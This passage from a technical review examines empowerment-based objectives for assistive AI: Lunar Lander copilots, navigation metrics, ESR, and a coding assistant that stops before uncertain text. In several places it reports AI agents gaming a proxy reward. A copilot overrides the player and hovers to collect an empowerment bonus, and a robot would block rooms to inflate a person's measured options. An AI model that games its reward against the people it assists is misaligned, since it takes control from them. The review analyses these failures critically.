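The second test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The landing site is random, and most people find the game very hard. Du and colleagues added a copilot that receives the player's input and can replace it with another action. Its design comes from earlier work by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in which the copilot overrides the player only if the player's action seems worse than the best one by more than a set margin.

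The copilot receives the lander's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the landing site. Its reward depends on landing successfully at the site, and one version also receives the variance proxy as a bonus. To calculate the bonus, Du and colleagues simulated ten random flights from each state and took the variance of the lander's final positions. They tried weights for the bonus from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results with 0.001.

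Both copilots earn reward for landing in the right place, and both can learn to guess that place from the player's inputs, so the study does not compare empowerment with goal inference. A reviewer pointed out that using the landing reward with the empowerment bonus combines help toward a specific goal with help that ignores goals. The landing reward is necessary because a lander close to the ground has fewer places to go, so the bonus alone would discourage landing. When the weight on the bonus was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

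Du and colleagues first tested the copilots with simulated pilots, which they made by impairing a pilot that landed 58.2 percent of the time on its own. The table shows how often each impaired pilot landed, alone and with the best copilot of each type.

| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last action 85 percent of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
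| Takes a wrong action 30 percent of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers sideways toward the site but never uses the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The bonus helped three of the four pilots and made almost no difference to the one that repeats its actions. The gain for the pilot that never acts cannot come from greater human influence, so the copilot must have landed more often by itself. A higher landing rate is therefore not enough to show that a copilot has given the pilot more control.

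In the user study, 20 people aged 21 to 49 practiced for 25 rounds and then played 50 rounds with each copilot. Half began with one copilot and half with the other, and nobody knew how the two differed. Both copilots had already trained for 500 rounds with the simulated pilot that repeats itself, and they kept learning as people played.

Participants landed 33 percent of the time with the bonus copilot and 17 percent of the time with the copilot that lacked the bonus, with standard deviations of 7 and 9 points. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance alone (p < 0.0001). This comparison doesn't measure either copilot against flying alone.

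The survey results were less clear. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants agreed more strongly that the bonus copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55), the only difference that remained significant after correction for the number of questions. They also agreed more, on average, that they had enough control over the lander with the bonus (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference could be chance (corrected p = 0.175). When asked to compare the two copilots, participants most often chose the strongest preference for the bonus copilot, although the average was only 4.9.

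Participants said the bonus copilot kept the lander steadier but left them with less control over the side thrusters. Most could manage with less control because a slow lander is easier to guide. In example flights on Du and colleagues' project page, the bonus copilot also slows the lander down, while the other copilot lets it build up speed and crash, or sometimes takes over and steers away from the landing site.

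Nobody programmed the copilot to stabilize the lander, so this is a success for the bonus. But the simulated flights apply random actions directly to the lander, so the bonus measures how the lander could move from its current state rather than the human's channel. It does not depend on whether the copilot does what the player asks. A copilot can therefore earn the bonus by hovering and ignoring the player, as it did when the bonus was weighted too heavily.

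The study is still valuable because it involved real people, and Du and colleagues believe it was the first to use the idea of empowerment successfully with human users. It supports the claim that rewarding a copilot for keeping the lander maneuverable helps people land. It is weaker evidence that the copilot increased the players' own influence, because Du and colleagues did not measure that influence.

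### Counting another agent's options

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2022), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, also reward a robot for what another agent could do next, but they leave that agent's actions out of most of the calculation. They call the other agent the leader and define three measures of how much choice it has:

- Discrete choice is the number of states in which the leader might be after n steps.
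- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, H(Sₙ | s), given how the leader actually behaves.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, H(A | s).

Discrete choice is the easiest to understand but is impractical when there are very many states. It also gives a state that the leader almost never reaches the same weight as a common one. Entropic choice accounts for how likely the leader is to reach each state. Immediate choice is a shortcut for looking one step ahead, and it equals entropic choice if each action leads to a different state.

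To see what these measures lose, compare entropic choice with the mutual information between actions and outcomes:

I(A; Sₙ | s) = H(Sₙ | s) − H(Sₙ | A, s)

Entropic choice keeps only the first term on the right. This makes no difference in a deterministic world, where the second term is zero. In a noisy world, randomness also increases entropic choice, even though the person doesn't control it.

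| Situation | Entropic choice | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Random presses, trolley follows them | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Random presses, trolley picks an end at random | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Door that sticks half of the time, person equally likely to wait or try | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Person always steps east on firm ground | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the second row, a robot that drives the trolley at random would earn as much reward as one that does what the person asks. The variance proxy has the same weakness because it also measures the spread of outcomes regardless of what caused it. However, a robot can estimate entropic choice by watching where the leader goes, without knowing which actions took it there.

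The last row shows a different limitation. Entropic choice depends on the leader's actual behavior, so a decisive leader has little of it, as with effective empowerment. Immediate choice makes this problem worse because it rewards the robot for raising the upper limit on effective empowerment, whether or not the leader's influence rises. A leader locked in a single cell and trying to move in random directions would have an immediate choice of 2.32 bits but no influence on where they are. Assuming that each action leads to a different state rules this case out, but a robot that relies on this assumption cannot detect when it is false.

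Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the measures on several simulated tasks. In one, the leader can reach its goal only through a door that the robot must open. In another, the leader's goal is in a dead end, and the robot could block the entrance. A robot that values the leader's options has some reason to block it, because few states can be reached from inside a dead end. The other tasks include gathering food, some of which takes more than one agent to collect, and a game of tag in which the robot can protect the leader from its pursuers.

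Franzmeyer and colleagues found that their robots did about as well as robots explicitly trained to cooperate, and in some cases better, even though their reward contained no information about the leader's goal. They may have done better in those cases because a measure of choice gives a robot feedback at every step, while a robot rewarded only for the leader's success gets feedback rarely. The leaders were artificial agents, so the tests don't show whether people would benefit from the same help.

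### Empowerment as a yardstick for robot navigation

Human empowerment can also be used to evaluate robots that were not trained to increase it. Engineers usually judge a robot that moves through a crowd by whether it reaches its destination without collisions and how much distance it keeps from people. *In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) proposes also measuring the empowerment of the people the robot passes.

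They look one step ahead. The state is a map centered on the person, which records for each nearby cell whether someone is there and how fast they are moving. Three neural networks produce the estimate. The first predicts the person's action from the current map, the second predicts the next map from that action, and the third tries to work out the action from the next map. The score for an action is

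log q(a | s′) − log ω(a | s)

where ω is the first network's probability for the action and q is the third network's. With logarithms to base 2, an action that had a probability of one quarter before the outcome was known and one half afterward contributes 1 bit.

Baddam and colleagues define human empowerment as a maximum over the person's possible policies, but they train the first network to imitate observed actions. Their estimate is therefore closer to effective empowerment, and it depends on how people in the data walked. The second network predicts a single next map instead of a range, so the estimate largely misses how much influence people lose when outcomes are uncertain.

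In simulations by Baddam and colleagues, a robot and several simulated people start around a circle and cross to the opposite side, so they all meet near the middle. The people's average empowerment fell as they converged and recovered as they moved apart. It was also lower in larger crowds. In the one episode the researchers plotted, a standard measure of discomfort stayed at zero most of the time and jumped only at close encounters, whereas empowerment declined gradually beforehand. This makes empowerment a useful early sign that a person is running out of room.

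Baddam and colleagues then compared four navigation policies over 500 trials each:

| Policy | How the robot moves | Trials in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | straight ahead at constant speed | 5% |
| ORCA | by a fixed rule for avoiding collisions | 45.6% |
| SARL | by reinforcement learning that weighs the people around it | 44% |
| SAC | by a general-purpose reinforcement learning method | 99% |

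Average empowerment under SAC and under Linear differed significantly from that under every other policy. Baddam and colleagues conclude that the measure can be used to distinguish navigation policies. This claim is modest, but the comparison is flawed because a collision ends the trial early and failed trials count toward the average. Baddam and colleagues note that a policy with a low success rate can therefore still have high empowerment. The two policies that stood out also had the highest and lowest success rates, so part of the difference may come from when the trials ended rather than from how the robots treated people.

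Each trial's score is also an average over everyone in the scene, so it can rise while one person loses influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) addresses a related concern.

The simulated people all followed the ORCA rule, so the experiments could not show whether real people would feel free to move or boxed in. Baddam and colleagues call for user studies to test whether the measure matches what people find considerate in a robot.

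## Learning the human's influence from data

To score a state, AvE needs a simulator that can start from that state and show where random actions lead. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers, Ellis and colleagues, introduces empowerment via successor representations (ESR), which doesn't need a simulator. With ESR, the robot learns from records of what people did and what happened afterward. A successor representation describes a situation by the states that tend to follow it.

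ESR estimates effective empowerment, which we can write as an average:

I(Aᴴ; S⁺ | s) = E[ log₂ ( p(S⁺ | s, Aᴴ) / p(S⁺ | s) ) ]

The numerator is the probability of the later state given the starting state and what the human did, and the denominator is its probability given only the starting state. For the robot that follows button presses with 10 percent error, if the person presses both buttons equally often, the ratio is 0.9/0.5 when the robot follows the press, which contributes 0.85 bits. When it errs, the ratio is 0.1/0.5, which contributes −2.32 bits. The weighted average is again 0.53 bits.

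To get examples of S⁺, the robot picks a moment in a recording, draws a number of steps K from a geometric distribution, and looks up the state K steps later. If γ is 0.9, K is 1 in 10 percent of draws, 2 in 9 percent, and 10 on average. The robot can do this from recordings alone, without knowing how the world works.

### Three representations and a matching task

The probabilities in the fraction are hard to learn directly when a state is something like an image of a kitchen, because there are too many possible images. But the robot only needs their ratio. Myers and colleagues train neural networks that turn their inputs into vectors, or lists of numbers:

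| Representation | What the network receives |
|---|---|
| φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) | the state and both players' current actions |
| φ′(s, aᴿ) | the state and the robot's action, without the human's |
| ψ(g) | a possible later state g |

The score for how well a later state fits a situation is the inner product of two vectors, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results.

The networks learn these scores from a matching task. The robot takes N recorded moments, draws a later state for each, and shuffles the later states. It then trains the networks to match each moment to its later state among the N candidates, and each later state to its moment. The contrastive loss exponentiates the scores, rescales them into probabilities, and is higher when the correct match gets a low probability. One round of matching uses φ and ψ, and another uses φ′ and ψ.

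Matching well requires the ratio that the robot needs. One of the N candidates came from p(g | s, aᴿ, aᴴ), and the others came from the overall mix of later states, p(g). By Bayes' rule, the chance that a candidate is the right one is proportional to p(g | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / p(g), so the best possible scores are the logarithms of this ratio plus a constant. (If the networks matched in only one direction, the constant could differ from moment to moment.) After enough training:

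φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) · ψ(g) = log [ p(g | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / p(g) ] − log C₁

φ′(s, aᴿ) · ψ(g) = log [ p(g | s, aᴿ) / p(g) ] − log C₂

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels p(g):

(φ − φ′) · ψ(g) = log [ p(g | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / p(g | s, aᴿ) ] + log (C₂/C₁)

Suppose a person pushes the trolley by hand, left or right equally often, while the robot stands still. In 10 percent of all recorded states, the trolley is one meter to the left. After a push to the left, the probability that it is there is 1, which is 10 times the overall rate, or 3.32 bits. If we don't know which way the person pushed, the probability is one half, which is 5 times the overall rate, or 2.32 bits. The difference is 1 bit, and it would be the same if the overall rate were 2 or 40 percent.

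The leftover constant adds the same amount to every reward, so it doesn't change which robot policy is best as long as the robot cannot affect how long the task lasts.

Both φ and φ′ include the robot's current action, but the definition of effective empowerment does not. ESR therefore estimates the human's influence given what the robot is doing at that moment. This estimate can be higher than the human's real influence, because it does not penalize the robot for noise in its current action. For example, a robot that pushes the trolley in a random direction leaves the person with 0.5 bits of influence. But once we know which way the robot pushed, the person's push determines where the trolley goes, so the estimate is 1 bit.

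The opposite error would occur in a game where the human moves first. If the robot drives the trolley according to the person's press, we can already predict where the trolley will go from the robot's action, so the estimate is zero. ESR avoids this case because its robot chooses its action from the state alone. Myers and colleagues included the robot's action because the robot learned much less well without it, especially on their harder tasks. They suspect that knowing the action makes the matching task less noisy.

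### The training loop

The robot and its representations start out random and improve together:

1. The human and the robot act for a while, and the robot stores what happened.
2. The networks practice matching on the stored records.
3. For each stored step, the robot calculates the reward (φ − φ′) · ψ(g), where g is a state that followed later.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the robot's policy toward higher total reward, and the loop begins again.

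Each reward is a noisy sample, and it is negative when the person's action made the later state less likely. Only the average reward estimates the person's influence. The robot also has to take later rewards into account. In a comparison by Myers and colleagues, a robot that valued only the immediate reward did far worse than one that discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

The loop uses no set of candidate goals and no model of how people choose. However, the robot must be able to see the person's actions, which Myers and colleagues list as a main limitation. It must also learn by trial and error alongside the person, who at first has to work with a robot that behaves randomly.

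### An average divergence, not the largest one

Myers and colleagues also give a geometric picture of what the robot is maximizing, and one statement in it needs correcting. It concerns d(a), the number that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm calculates for each action a. This number is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the futures after a and the average future. Mutual information is the average of these divergences, weighted by how often the human chooses each action:

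I(Aᴴ; S⁺ | s) = Σₐ πᴴ(a | s) · d(a)

Their Remark 3.1 instead equates mutual information with the largest d(a). If a person at the sticking door waits half the time and tries to open it half the time, the divergences are 0.415 bits for waiting and 0.208 bits for trying. The mutual information is their average, 0.311 bits, but the remark would give 0.415 bits.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose a person in the center of the 5 × 5 room steps east 90 percent of the time and chooses each of the other four actions 2.5 percent of the time. Over one step, each rare action has a divergence of log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits, while the mutual information is only 0.67 bits. The remark's value of 5.32 bits exceeds the person's empowerment of 2.32 bits, and it would grow if the person chose the rare actions less often.

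*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026), a later paper also co-written by Myers, gives the correct version. It proves that the average divergence equals the largest when the choice of behavior achieves the channel's capacity. Every behavior in use then has the same divergence from the average future, and that shared value is the capacity. In the door example, this happens when the person waits 60 percent of the time.

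The mistake does not affect ESR's experiments, because the reward estimates the average, but it changes how we should interpret them. The remark suggests that the robot enlarges the set of futures the person could reach, whereas the reward measures how widely the person's present behavior spreads over that set.

### Tests with blocks and in a simulated kitchen

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR on the grid with heavy blocks from the AvE study. They used 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks and averaged the results over 20 training runs. With 2 blocks, ESR and AvE reached similar reward, but ESR took longer. With 5 or more, ESR earned clearly more, and AvE did worse than a robot that moved blocks at random. The two comparison robots that inferred goals or rewards also failed on all but the easiest version.

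So AvE's perfect record in its original tests, which had only two or four blocks, did not carry over to more crowded grids.

The second test used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated human was a policy trained to imitate recorded behavior. The robot carried ingredients and dishes. The table shows the average reward in three kitchen layouts, with the standard error for ESR.

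| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR had the highest score in every layout, beating the random robot by 21 to 40 percent. This is good evidence that the learned signal is useful, since the robot never received a reward for finished dishes. It is weaker evidence against inferring rewards, because the reward-inferring robot in this comparison had failed to learn the task. It did no better than the random robot in two layouts and barely better in the third. A robot that inferred rewards well might still beat ESR. The comparison also lacks a robot that knew the true reward, which would have shown how much better a robot could do.

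Myers and colleagues describe an episode from Coordination Ring in which the robot waits for the human to put an onion into an empty pot, then adds another to the same pot, although a different pot is nearly full. They interpret this as following the human's lead, because the robot's onion increases the effect of the human's. A robot whose only goal was to finish a dish might have chosen the fuller pot.

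All the humans in these experiments were simulated. The paper also proves that, under strong assumptions about what people want, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the human's average reward, but the experiments do not test those assumptions.

### Where a coding assistant should stop

Programmers who use an AI assistant have a problem much like that of the person in the corridor. The assistant suggests the next piece of code, and the programmer accepts or rejects it. A long suggestion often starts well and then builds in a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and undo. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) presents Empower, a method for training a language model to stop before that happens. The aim is for the assistant to write the obvious parts and leave the next real choice to the programmer.

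The state is the text of the program so far. Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens. To create a training example, Ellis and colleagues cut a finished program at a random point and ask how much of the text that follows the assistant should learn to suggest. They take the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ p̂(continuation | program so far) < η

where p̂ is the probability that a language model gives to the whole continuation, and the threshold η sets how much surprise they allow. The continuation must therefore have a probability above 2⁻ᵑ. The assistant then trains to write exactly this text and stop.

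Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. The first four have a joint probability of 0.83, and adding the fifth lowers it to 0.33. If η is 0.32, the lower limit is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer.

The model that supplies the probabilities is given the code but not the problem the programmer is trying to solve. If the next token depends on the problem, it will be hard to predict from the code alone, and the assistant will learn to stop there. The programmer, who knows the problem, can then supply the token. This rule is a little like goal inference, but it only marks the places where the goal seems to matter and never guesses the goal itself.

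Ellis and colleagues connect the rule to empowerment through the entropy limit. A person's effective empowerment is at most the entropy of their next action, so they cannot have much influence through text that is easy to predict. The rule relies on three approximations: it uses this upper limit in place of the influence itself, it uses a language model's probabilities in place of the person's, and it estimates entropy from the single continuation in the data. This last estimate can be far off for any one token. A choice between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits, but a single example gives an estimate of either 0.15 or 3.32 bits.

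Unlike ESR, Empower requires no interaction during training. Existing text is enough, and nobody has to rate suggestions.

### Tests with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained the assistants on 4,138 programming-contest problems, each with one attempted solution written by a language model rather than a person. They then tested the assistants on 554 other contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, with a large language model in the programmer's role. In each round, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and added up to 10 tokens of its own, for at most 50 rounds. The threshold η was 0.32.

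The baselines included the untrained assistant, with or without a cap on the length of its suggestions, and assistants trained to continue for 10 tokens, 20 tokens, or a random number from 1 to 30. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
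| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six combinations, though in the fifth its lead was only about the size of each result's standard error. The baselines with fixed or random lengths show that shorter suggestions alone do not explain the gain.

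According to the abstract, the average improvement over a trained baseline is 192 percent. That figure matches only one pair of results, the 28.2 percent in the fourth row against 9.7 percent for the assistant trained to write 20 tokens. The average improvement over the same baseline across all six combinations is about 107 percent.

Ellis and colleagues also calculated a score that gives credit only for correct programs and reduces that credit for every token the programmer had to read or write. Empower again came first each time, but it did not always have the highest acceptance rate. When Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer, it accepted more suggestions from an untrained assistant with a 10-token cap than from Empower, but its programs passed less often with that assistant. People may also readily accept short suggestions that don't help them much.

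Two features of the study limit what we can conclude. The simulated programmer could not change code once it was in the program, so any mistake it accepted was permanent. Real programmers can delete mistakes, so an overconfident assistant harms them less. The study also lacks results for the simulated programmers working alone, so we can't tell whether the assistants helped or just did different amounts of damage.

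### The study with 18 programmers

Eighteen people then tried two assistants based on Llama-3.1-8B. One used Empower, and the other was the untrained model with suggestions capped at 20 tokens. Ellis and colleagues chose this pair after people in a pilot study tended to prefer them. Each person worked on one of two short Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew it.

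| Measure | Empower | Capped baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

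The preference for Empower (p = 0.015) and the differences in acceptance (p = 0.0002) and deletion (p = 0.012) are unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Participants evidently preferred an assistant that interrupted them less.

The deletion result is harder to interpret because Empower's suggestions were about half as long as the baseline's. If the suggestions people accepted were of average length, they deleted about 22 percent of the text from Empower and 16 percent of the text from the baseline. However, 17 of the 18 participants said they had to delete Empower's suggestions less often.

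Only one of the assistants had trained on thousands of programs, so they differed in training as well as in where they stopped. The simulations separated these two factors by including assistants that trained on the same data but stopped at other points, but the human study did not.

The threshold is the larger problem. In the study with people, η was 4 instead of 0.32, so a continuation needed a probability of only 1/16 instead of 0.80. At that setting, the training text can run through three consecutive 50/50 choices before it has to end. This assistant may still have left more decisions to people than the baseline did. But the study tested a much looser version of the rule than the simulations did, so it does not show that people like an assistant that stops at the first real choice.

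### Whether predictability measures influence

The rule stops at text that is hard to predict, on the theory that the person's choice matters there. A programmer might call a variable "total", "result" or "sum". The name is hard to predict but usually doesn't change what the program does. Elsewhere, the programmer has to choose between "less than" and "less than or equal to". A language model may be 95 percent sure of the first, even though the choice may decide whether the program works. Empower would tend to stop at the name and fill in the comparison.

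Whether this is a failure to measure influence depends on what counts as the state. Ellis and colleagues define it as the program's text. If nobody deletes anything, the later text contains the token the person wrote, so the remaining uncertainty about that token, H(Aᴴ | S⁺, s), is zero and the entropy limit becomes an exact equality. In that sense, writing unpredictable text does influence the state, but only because the state includes the tokens written, much as the person being carried down the corridor influences the position of their own legs.

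If the state is what the program does when it runs, entropy no longer equals influence, but it is still an upper limit on it. The rule is therefore right that fully predictable text carries no influence. Less predictable text may carry a lot of influence or none, and the assistant cannot determine which from predictability alone. It would have to compare what each alternative leads to, for example by running both versions of the program. ESR tries to make this comparison by checking how later states vary with the person's action, but Empower leaves it out.

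The decisions programmers want to keep for themselves only partly overlap with unpredictable text. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) analyzed 1,535 responses from developers about how much autonomy they would accept from AI in their work. One developer refused to hand over "final judgment calls on ambiguous or high-stakes decisions". A language model's uncertainty can help identify ambiguous decisions, but it doesn't indicate how high the stakes are.

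*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) takes a more direct approach, building a coding assistant around the design decisions in a task. Its user study compares Aporia with Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, on open-ended changes to a conference-management system. One of the study's questions is how well developers can discover and state the decisions they face. This ability is closer to what Empower is supposed to protect than acceptance rates are.

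### Other uses of the idea in 2026

Conversational assistants raise the same issue outside programming. Developers train many of them with a preference model, which scores responses according to what people would favor. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested whether these scores discourage responses that take judgment away from the user. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke such responses, sampled 32 answers, and checked what happened as they selected more strongly for high scores. They conclude that standard preference training may not reliably reduce disempowerment if it mainly captures how satisfied people are in the moment, and call for preference models that include empowerment as a training signal. In this work, empowerment is judged by another language model rather than measured in bits.

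Nobody has yet trained a robot at this scale on what a person could do rather than what they do. Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximizes empowerment itself when states are continuous and have many dimensions. Their experiments use small grids. In one, an empowerment-seeking agent fetches a key that opens more of the grid, then walks to the center of the room. Ji and colleagues suggest that existing methods for learning varied skills could help estimate empowerment, because the best possible set of skills reaches the channel capacity that defines it. A robot that only watches people would still lack the data to estimate their empowerment.

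*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) assumes that the AI has a model of how people behave given each goal they might have, an assumption ESR was designed to avoid. This model lets the AI account for people's limited rationality and what they know about its likely actions. A robot using this objective could distinguish between the trolley driver whose reversed rule the person has learned and one whose rule they don't know. That difference affects ESR only if it changes how the person acts.

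## Influence compared with attaining goals

Rewarding a robot for people's influence does not guarantee that they get what they want, but *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which introduced ESR, gives a theoretical reason to expect that they will.

### A theorem about effective empowerment and reward

Theorem 3.1 of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* states that

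√E ≤ (β/e) · J

Here E is the person's effective empowerment, added up over time with discounting. J is the person's average reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. β measures how rational the person is, and e is about 2.72. Rearranging gives J ≥ (e/β) · √E, so a robot that raises effective empowerment also raises a minimum for the person's average reward. The theorem uses natural logarithms, so E is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). It makes four assumptions:

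- The person's reward function comes from a uniform distribution over all ways of dividing a fixed amount of value among the states, so no state is more likely to matter than any other.
- Some pair of human and robot policies can reach every state.
- The person is Boltzmann-rational. The probability of each action is proportional to e raised to β times its value.
- The discount factor γ is close to 1, so the later state S⁺ typically lies far in the future.

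The proof links empowerment to reward through the person's goal. At a long horizon, the current action no longer affects S⁺ directly, but it still carries information about S⁺ because the goal that led to the action also determines where the person spends their time later. The action therefore carries at most as much information about S⁺ as it does about the goal. It can carry information about the goal only if the person finds some actions better than others, and a person who tends to choose the better actions earns reward.

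The proof in the appendix conditions E on past states and past human actions but not on the goal. E therefore averages over everything the person might want, so even a decisive person can have a positive score, as in the earlier example of coffee and tea.

But in the long-horizon limit, E no longer measures causal influence. Making the person take a different step now would not change the distant future. The action and the future are related only because both follow from the goal, like the matching ingredients in the kitchen.

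The theorem also needs a world in which no choice is permanent, because the first step of its proof requires more than the stated assumption about reaching every state. Suppose a person can wait, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and each room locks behind them for good. Every state is reachable from the start, so this case meets the assumption as written. If β is 1, the person chooses almost at random, but their choice of room still determines the rest of their future. Their effective empowerment approaches 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, and the square root of 0.69 is 0.83. The right-hand side of the theorem is at most 1/e, or 0.37, so the inequality fails.

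Even where the theorem holds, its guarantee weakens as people become more rational. The proof bounds E by the information that the person's actions carry about a single later state, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of states. In the 5 × 5 room, that limit is ln 25, or 3.22 nats, so the guaranteed reward is at most 4.88/β. This maximum is 0.49 when β is 10 and 0.05 when β is 100. The guarantee is zero for a perfectly rational person, even though such a person would choose the best action every time.

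We also cannot tell from a minimum which of two robots is better. The robot with the higher effective empowerment guarantees the person a higher minimum reward, but the person may still receive more with the other robot.

### Attainment, revelation and empowerment in one chain

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues start from goals instead. In their model, a person has one of N goals and keeps it for T steps. The robot doesn't know which goal the person has, and all N are equally likely to an outside observer.

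Goal attainment, C(s, g), is the probability that the person would reach goal g from state s if they pursued it. If delay matters, a discount reduces this number for goals that take longer. Individual power combines the values for all the goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ over g of C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is at least 1. With ζ = 1, a person who can reach any of four goals with certainty has 2 bits of individual power, and a person who would succeed at each half the time has 1 bit.

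Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal G and the course of events ξ, meaning the whole sequence of states. It measures how much an observer would learn about the goal by watching what happens. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(Aᴴ → ξ | s) ≤ Emp(s)

where B(s) is a floor that rises with individual power. The next two quantities are goal revelation and the directed information from the person's actions to the course of events. Empowerment here is the closed-loop kind, which counts paths as well as destinations.

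The last inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over all rules for choosing actions, and the person's actual behavior, averaged over their possible goals, is one of those rules.

The middle inequality holds because the robot and the environment respond to the person's actions, not to the goal itself, so the goal can affect events only through those actions. The directed information splits into two parts:

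I(Aᴴ → ξ | s) = I(G; ξ | s) + I(Aᴴ → ξ | G, s)

The last term, which cannot be negative, is influence that the goal does not explain, such as the effect of random or exploratory moves. It is zero for someone who pursues each goal without randomness, so they use at most log₂ N bits of influence, however much empowerment they have.

The proof cannot use ordinary mutual information here, because people react to what they see. Suppose a lamp turns on or off at random, and a person who hopes for one or the other nods if they get their wish. The hope and the lamp are independent, but once we know that the person nodded, their hope tells us exactly what the lamp did. The earlier argument about the trolley buttons assumed that once we know the robot's action, nothing else helps us predict the outcome. That assumption fails if we replace the robot's action with the person's nod, because the nod comes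 after the outcome.

For the first inequality, imagine an observer who sees which goal the person reached and guesses that this was the one they wanted. This works if no course of events satisfies two goals. The observer is right at least as often as the average goal attainment. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits how uncertain the observer can still be:

B(s) = log₂ N − h(q) − q log₂(N − 1), where q = 1 − 2^I(s) / N

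Here q is the highest possible error rate, and h(q) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities q and 1 − q. The h(q) term accounts for the observer's uncertainty about whether the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the observer may also be unsure which of the other N − 1 goals is the true one. If q is higher than the error rate of random guessing, the floor is zero. With four goals, ζ = 1 and 90 percent attainment for each goal, the floor is 1.37 of a possible 2 bits. At 25 percent attainment it is zero, because a robot that ignored the person could do as well.

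The chain therefore implies that if a person can reliably attain many different goals, their empowerment must be at least correspondingly high, because the outcome reveals which goal they pursued. But high empowerment does not guarantee that a person can attain their goals.

### The toggle board

An example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues shows how much a person's influence can differ from their ability to attain goals. A person stands in a hall that leads to four rooms and wants to enter one of them. The hall also has a board with seven on-off switches, which affect nothing else. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. One robot leaves the switches working but blocks the rooms, while another opens the rooms but freezes the switches.

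| | Switches work, rooms blocked | Rooms open, switches frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Possible courses of events | 8³ = 512 | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Attainment of each goal | 0 | 1 |

With the first robot, the person has eight distinguishable options at every step: flip one of the seven switches or change nothing. With the second, they can enter one of the four rooms at one of the three steps, or never enter one. A robot that maximizes empowerment would block the rooms, because that gives the person 5.30 bits more empowerment. Adding switches or steps would increase this difference without limit.

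This result also holds if only the final state counts. The person can then produce 64 patterns of switches with the first robot, which is 6 bits, and end up in five places with the second, which is 2.32 bits. When paths count, two switches are enough instead of seven, because they give 27 courses of events and the open rooms allow only 13.

The person could use the switches to show the robot which room they want. That could raise goal revelation to 2 bits, but a robot that always blocks the rooms would still keep the person out.

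Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply this criticism to all the work on assistance through empowerment, including ESR. Effective empowerment does better in this example. If the person keeps trying to enter a room, they have no effective empowerment with the first robot, because none of their actions changes anything. With the second robot, their choice of room gives them 2 bits. The problem returns if they give up on the rooms and play with the switches instead, since a robot that learns from their behavior would then earn reward for keeping the switches working.

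### The scrambled interface

A person's goal can also be revealed without being attained. Suppose a person wants the trolley at the left or right end of its track and presses the matching button. The robot drives it there 90 percent of the time, and otherwise the trolley breaks down in the middle. An observer learns what the person wanted if the trolley reaches an end, but learns nothing if it breaks down. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits, attainment is 0.9 for each goal, and the floor is 0.53 bits.

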